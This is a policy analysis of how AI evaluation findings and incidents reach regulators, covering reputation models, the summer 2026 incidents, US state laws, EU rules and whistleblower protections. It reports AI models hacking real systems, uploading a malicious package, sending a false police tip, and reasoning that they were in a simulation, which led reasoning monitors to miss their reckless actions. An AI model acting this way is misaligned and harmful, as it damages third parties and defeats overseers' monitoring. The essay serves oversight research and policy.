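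| Agents target people and projects online | July 25–28 | AI Security Institute, July 28 | GitHub, before publication; public, August 4 |

In each case, the people running the tests discovered what had happened, although outsiders already had traces of it. The police had the false tip. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, had automatically removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded, after 15 real systems had run it. To outsiders, the tip looked like ordinary spam and the package looked like ordinary malware.

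Here the truth was another bad finding, and in three of the four rows it had to reach the regulator through the deployer, whereas Li assumes that the regulator simply observes it. A biased deployer could choose not to look for old incidents, or find one and not report it.

Anthropic did pass these findings on, including two break-ins that the victims had missed. That is evidence in its favour, but it had less freedom to stay quiet than it might seem. OpenAI had just drawn public attention to this kind of failure, and once Anthropic had told Irregular and the victims, any of them could have gone public. The January case came to light during preparations for an outside investigation. These cases don't show how Anthropic would treat an incident that nobody else was likely to hear about.

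### Who was to blame

Even if the regulator learns that something went wrong, reputation works as it does in the model only if she also forms a view about who misled her.

The regulator could learn little from the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It said that both sides could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully, and that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The news site CyberScoop described a setup error on the partner's side. Anthropic's attitude is sensible for an engineering team that wants people to admit mistakes, but a regulator learns less from it about how far to trust each firm next year. Irregular was also still investigating the break-ins itself.

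It is also not clear that either firm had misled anyone. According to Anthropic, neither knew about the connection until the July review, so they had no bad finding to hide. The failure counts against their competence but is very weak evidence of bias. The timing of Anthropic's disclosures is more informative about bias. It notified the victims three days after identifying the break-ins, and the public after six.

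In the Philadelphia case there was no outside evaluator to share the blame, and 81 days passed between the tip and the notice to the police. To judge Anthropic's candour, a regulator would want to know when someone in the company first noticed the tip, because the delay before then reflects weak monitoring and the rest reflects a choice about whom to tell and when.

The accepted explanation of an incident can also change. On July 30, Anthropic considered the three break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Six weeks later it had changed its view. It had first relied on the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but more thorough work showed that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic added that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A regulator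 who settled her view in August would have put too much of the blame on the test environment rather than the models.

### What incident databases add

A public list of incidents could help a regulator compare what companies and evaluators said with what happened, but the existing lists start from public disclosures. The AI Incident Database has entries for the summer's cases, with "reportedly" in the titles and a count of reports for each. The break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 has 16 reports and the British institute's case has 4, although the institute's case involved models from two companies and attempts to deceive real people. The counts seem to reflect press attention more than severity.

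*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The entry is dated September 1, a month after Anthropic's announcement, and its AI-generated summary mentions three affected organisations. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident eight days later.

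A regulator could not learn from either list whether someone had held back a warning. For that, each entry would need to include what the evaluator told the deployer before the incident and what the deployer told the regulator, with dates. The companies hold most of those records. A database built on voluntary disclosure also makes open companies look worse than secretive ones, so ranking companies by their number of entries would be a mistake.

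### Repeating the tests

A regulator who can't wait for events can have someone run the test again. Repeating the test is especially useful for AI because a model may behave differently each time, and a single incident shows only one possible behavior.

One of the models that broke into a real system eventually identified its target as real and stopped. On July 30 Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. Its researchers later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of these attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

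Anthropic also built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were right, it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

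In Li's model, repeat tests can partly make up for the regulator not learning the truth. Suppose the evaluator reports directly, and after every decision the regulator sees the result of a second test that is also right nine times in ten, with errors independent of the first. In the worked case, a biased evaluator then reports 23 per cent of its bad results, compared with 11 per cent when the regulator never learns the truth and 32 per cent when it always does.

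Repeating one test in ten, chosen at random, raises the share only from 11 to 12 per cent. An evaluator has only so much reputation to lose, so that loss can't grow to make up for rare checks. The regulator can, however, set a fine ten times as high when she checks a tenth as often. Spot checks therefore need a penalty or a payment attached, as they had in Gujarat.

If two AI tests use the same method, their errors are also unlikely to be independent. Before the summer, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. So repeating its existing tests a hundred times would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaved in such an exercise.

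Rereading old transcripts takes less work and can reveal things nobody thought to test for. The AI Security Institute is rechecking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. But the reader has to be hard to fool. Anthropic tested new automated monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour.

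When a deployer reruns its own tests or rereads its own logs, it can still choose whether to pass on any bad result. A public institute could do this work instead if it had the original version of the model. In the January incident, that was an early version of Opus 4.6 that never went on sale, and only Anthropic could have kept a copy.

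## Duties to report and routes around the deployer

A public institute can rerun a test only if it has the model, and a regulator can check a company's summary against the evaluator's report only if she has both. Whether they get this access depends largely on the law. Legislators can set penalties for missing or false reports, which give a biased deployer a reason to be honest even if it doesn't care what the regulator thinks of it. They can also let findings reach the regulator without passing through the deployer. American state laws on advanced AI rely mostly on penalties, while the European rules go further towards giving the regulator the evaluator's own report.

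### What a penalty can do

In the two-link worked case, a biased deployer passes on 19 per cent of the bad findings it receives. Suppose it also expects a penalty for hiding one, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If this expected penalty is 0.2, worth as much to the deployer as 20 points of permissiveness, a biased deployer passes on 44 per cent. The probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator rises from 0.35 to 0.44.

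At about 0.6, the deployer passes on everything. The regulator then hears of 66 per cent of bad findings, the same as if the evaluator reported to her directly. She misses the rest because a penalty on the deployer doesn't stop a biased evaluator from hiding its own results.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

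California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. But the law doesn't require outside tests, and a developer that commissions one can keep the evaluator's report to itself.

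In the office assistant example, the company would have to mention the split-request attack only if it affected a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Even then, the company could write the summary in its own words, as long as they weren't misleading.

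A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A bad test result doesn't count as an incident, and the summer's break-ins during testing probably didn't either. The only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that found neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act includes a duty to report near misses or a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually.

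The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same summaries. Developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and the reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The consolidated text takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an earlier, tougher version required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million.

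The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm. This is ordinary fairness to a defendant, but it leaves considerable room for the blame sharing in Li's model.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This duty starts in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

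The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It can forbid copying or require the auditor to read material on its premises. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor then gives the developer a signed report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its redactions. It may redact only as needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

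The state therefore receives the auditor's own words, except for the passages that the developer chooses to redact. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. However, the act does not require developers to supply them.

The audit also covers compliance rather than the model's safety, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework could get a clean report. Still, an auditor who compared the red team's original report with the published summary might notice that the fifteenth class of attacks was missing, and would then have to decide whether the omission was a material deviation from the law.

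Developers had some influence on these terms. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must also keep technical documentation that includes test results and hand it over on request.

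Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This comes closer than any of the state laws to giving a regulator the evaluator's own account. A restrictive contract might still keep an evaluator's report out, and the developer usually helps write that contract.

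The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incomplete or misleading information. Few other authorities have such powers. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that host no leading developer and found that only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its findings.

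| Law | What the authority receives | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Does the outside evaluator's report reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unredacted model report at release, from signatories; documents on request | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, from signatories, if confidentiality terms allow |
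| California SB 53 | Summaries | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries; yearly audit report from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The auditor's, with redactions |

European and state penalties differ greatly for a large company. Suppose a developer with a turnover of 10 billion dollars can avoid a delay costing 50 million by hiding a finding. A state fine of 1 million wouldn't outweigh that saving even if the developer were certain to pay it. The European maximum would be 300 million, which would deter the developer if the chance of paying were more than one in six. State fines may matter more than their size suggests, because a successful case would publicly establish that the company had misled people, which would hurt its reputation with every regulator.

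### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The incidents of summer 2026 gave the Commission an early chance to use its powers. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

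Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this testing because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test that reached a real company's systems by mistake would count, because the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have the least authority before a model's release, when a bad finding could most affect that release.

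The questions also came after the companies had published accounts of what happened. A power to demand documents works best when the regulator already has some idea of what to ask for, so it is less useful for uncovering a finding that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Bills about who may evaluate

California passed two further laws about evaluators themselves in September 2026. SB 813, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant operates independently of the company it assesses and reaches its conclusions without that company's control. A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report doesn't have to include its findings. The law doesn't require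 developers to hire a designated organisation.

The other law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check compliance with state law must register and give their report to the company they audited. They can't negotiate for a job with that company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

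The law also bars an audit firm from punishing employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version describes this protection as covering reports that the auditor itself broke the rules. Under that wording, an employee could report her firm for a dishonest audit, but wouldn't necessarily be protected for telling the state about bad results that an honest audit had found and the client had hidden.

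The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Department of Commerce would oversee the licensing of assessors. That would prevent a developer from choosing a friendly assessor that has no licence, but a licence alone doesn't determine who receives the results.

### How other auditors get past their clients

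American securities law gives an auditor a way around its client, but only after the client has had a chance to act. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when the auditor of a public company finds signs of an illegal act. The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management fails to put it right, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign as a result, the auditor reports to the full board.
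3. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't get a copy, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

The third step solves a problem that an AI evaluator would also face. An evaluator can't correct a deployer's omission of a finding if it never learns what the deployer told the regulator. Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports.

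Auditors rarely reach the fourth step, or even the third. A 2003 review by the US General Accounting Office found that the SEC had received only about 30 reports under the section since it took effect, although auditors examined thousands of public companies every year. A lack of fraud can't explain the low figure, because the frauds at Enron and WorldCom came to light in the same period.

The figure alone doesn't show whether the threat works, because clients correct problems once an auditor mentions the board, or whether auditors miss illegal acts or judge them immaterial to avoid losing a client. But an AI law that copied the section's conditions would leave the evaluator to decide whether a finding was serious enough, and a dependent evaluator would have a strong incentive to decide that it wasn't.

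Under the EU's Digital Services Act, audit reports reach regulators without the auditor having to accuse anyone. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The company gets the report first, then must send the complete report to the Commission and a national authority without undue delay and publish a version within three months. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but must tell the authorities why.

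The report still passes through the platform, but the platform has little opportunity to change the message because it would have to forge a signed report or illegally withhold it. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, found that platforms had failed to meet some obligations, even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors.

Illinois has almost the same arrangement, but the state gets the redacted report. Its legislature could close most of the gap by requiring developers to send officials the full report and redact only the public version.

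### Sending the report to both at once

An evaluator could also send its full report to the deployer and the regulator on the same day. In the worked example, this raises the share of bad findings that reach the regulator from 35 to 66 per cent, because it removes both the second filter and the blame sharing.

The deployer could still reply. Kalkar and colleagues would give it a set period to fix a problem or dispute a finding, and would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In the office assistant example, the company might say it had repaired the filter. The regulator would already know that 32 of 40 attacks had succeeded, and could ask for proof that the repair worked.

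Neither proposal goes quite as far as having evaluators report to the regulator and the company at the same time in every case. In the tiered system that Kalkar and colleagues propose, only the body that oversees evaluators would always get the full report when the company does. That body could be part of a government agency, which would be nearly the same as reporting to the regulator. If it were a separate organisation, it would add a step between the evaluator and the regulator, though it would have no product to sell. Brundage and colleagues would share full reports with company boards and executives, and with regulators in some cases.

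An evaluator that reports directly to the regulator still needs its client's goodwill, and a deployer may resent a report it can't control more than one it can. In the model, however, this can do only limited damage. Even if every biased evaluator hid all its bad results for fear of losing the client, the objective half would still report theirs, and the regulator would hear of 50 per cent of bad results instead of 35.

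If the regulator suspects evaluators of being alarmist, they report less honestly to her directly than through a developer, as in the earlier example of opposed biases. She still learns more from direct reports in that example, because the developer no longer hides real problems.

### A right or a duty to warn

A less disruptive arrangement would have the deployer pass on the report and let the evaluator go to the regulator only if the deployer didn't. The next table adds this possibility to the two-link worked case. It assumes that a hidden finding has some chance of reaching the regulator by another route, and that she then knows for certain the deployer hid it.

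| Chance that a hidden finding comes out another way | Share of bad findings a biased deployer passes on | Probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| About 0.54 or more | 1 | 0.66 |

Once the chance passes about 54 per cent, a biased deployer risks too much by hiding anything. The regulator then learns as much as she would from direct reports, even though the evaluator never has to warn her. This is the optimistic explanation for why reports under section 10A are rare.

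Fines work much better when there is a route around the deployer. If a hidden finding comes out only one time in ten, a fine would have to be worth nearly five times the difference between complete restriction and complete permissiveness to make the deployer pass on everything. If it comes out three times in ten, the fine would only have to be worth about nine tenths of that difference.

A duty to warn has two advantages over a right to warn. An evaluator that exercises a right has chosen to embarrass its client and may not be invited back, while one under a duty can say that it had no choice and that any competitor would have had to do the same. A duty also fits existing contracts better. The OpenAI terms described earlier let a tester disclose what the law requires, so that exception would cover a warning made under a legal duty. A right to warn would probably need a further rule making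 the confidentiality clause unenforceable.

EU law already requires the financial auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies to tell the supervisor promptly about certain serious problems. Disclosing these problems in good faith does not breach the auditor's contract.

None of the three state laws gives AI evaluators a similar duty. SB 53 lets any member of the public, including an evaluator, report a critical safety incident, but a bad test result doesn't usually qualify as one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning legal protection for good-faith work. California's legislature adopted only the whistleblower protection, in SB 53. Brundage and colleagues would make safe harbours conditional on following good auditing practice, so that they wouldn't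 protect careless evaluators.

A duty to report could also make evaluators too cautious. An evaluator that faces a penalty for silence but not for a needless warning will report anything that might look serious later. It might also avoid looking closely at areas where it expects trouble, since it has no duty to report what it hasn't found.

### Employees who disclose

Employees can reveal findings from a company's own tests, which a reporting duty on outside evaluators would not cover. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, the employee reported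 being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities as a result.

California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish such an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also can't use a contract to stop her. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for other reasons.

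New York's act has no comparable section. In the other two states, staff outside risk work have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. California's list of recipients includes the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the employee or the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes outside evaluators.

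This gap is relevant to a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three researchers in October 2026 and accused them of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation alone isn't enough to tell whether they had a safety concern or whether the information related to one. But even a researcher who gave METR clear evidence of a catastrophic danger could not rely on SB 53's own protection for that disclosure, though she could if she gave the same evidence to the attorney general.

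Evaluators rely on candid conversations with staff. After the dismissals, an engineer at any AI company might wait for formal permission before telling an evaluator that a safeguard often fails. Companies have a reasonable interest in controlling which secrets are disclosed, and evaluators have no legal power to act on what they hear. Adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients would still help, if the protection covered only evidence of serious danger and the evaluators had to keep it secure.

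European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers contractors and people who work for them as well as employees. They can report directly to an authority, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove their protection. A member of an outside red team could be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had broken the law. But she might still have to keep an alarming result confidential if it didn't point to a breach.

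In the model, employees who might reveal a hidden finding have the same effect as evaluators who might warn the regulator. If there is a one in ten chance that an employee reveals a hidden finding, a biased deployer passes on 27 per cent of bad findings instead of 19. The deployer may also respond by telling fewer employees about its findings, which the model leaves out.

### Fewer tests, leaks and too many reports

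In Li's model, the evaluator always runs the test. In practice, a company might invite fewer outside evaluators if it knew that every bad result would go straight to the regulator.

In the worked case, direct reporting would bring the regulator fewer bad findings than the existing chain if companies cancelled more than about 47 per cent of tests at random. Companies are more likely to cancel the tests they expect to fail, so a smaller cut could have the same effect. A company that cancelled a test would also lose the chance to learn about a problem and fix it.

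A company could instead keep testing but choose less candid evaluators. In the worked case, half of evaluators are objective, and direct reporting would lose all its advantage over the existing chain if that share fell to about 19 per cent. That is a large fall, but a company needs to find only one compliant evaluator.

These risks are a strong argument for requiring the test as well as the report. A developer in Illinois won't be able to avoid its yearly audit, although it can still look for a lenient auditor. As another safeguard, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators could issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence. A company that refused access would then have a visible gap in its record instead of a clean result. For voluntary tests, a regulator might do better to start with a right to warn about severe dangers, which would give companies less reason to stop inviting evaluators.

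The risk of leaks is a more limited objection. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the Illinois exemption also covers unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes. California and Illinois also restrict reports on internal use to officials who need to see them. These rules would not stop a determined hacker, and an emergency management agency may be easier to break into than an AI company. But even if officials had to read the most sensitive evidence at the company's offices, the evaluator could send them its conclusions directly.

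The number of reports might become a problem too. The regulator in the model reads everything without effort, but a real one could receive dozens of long reports on each new AI system. A company or evaluator could then bury the important result by sending the whole file. A standard first page giving the worst result in each area would help, with transcripts attached for checking.

Legislators might prefer to limit the volume of reports by setting a threshold for seriousness, but a high threshold could defeat the purpose. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The failed filter in the office assistant would almost certainly fall below that threshold, so the regulator could receive the red team's full report on time and still have no power to delay the release.
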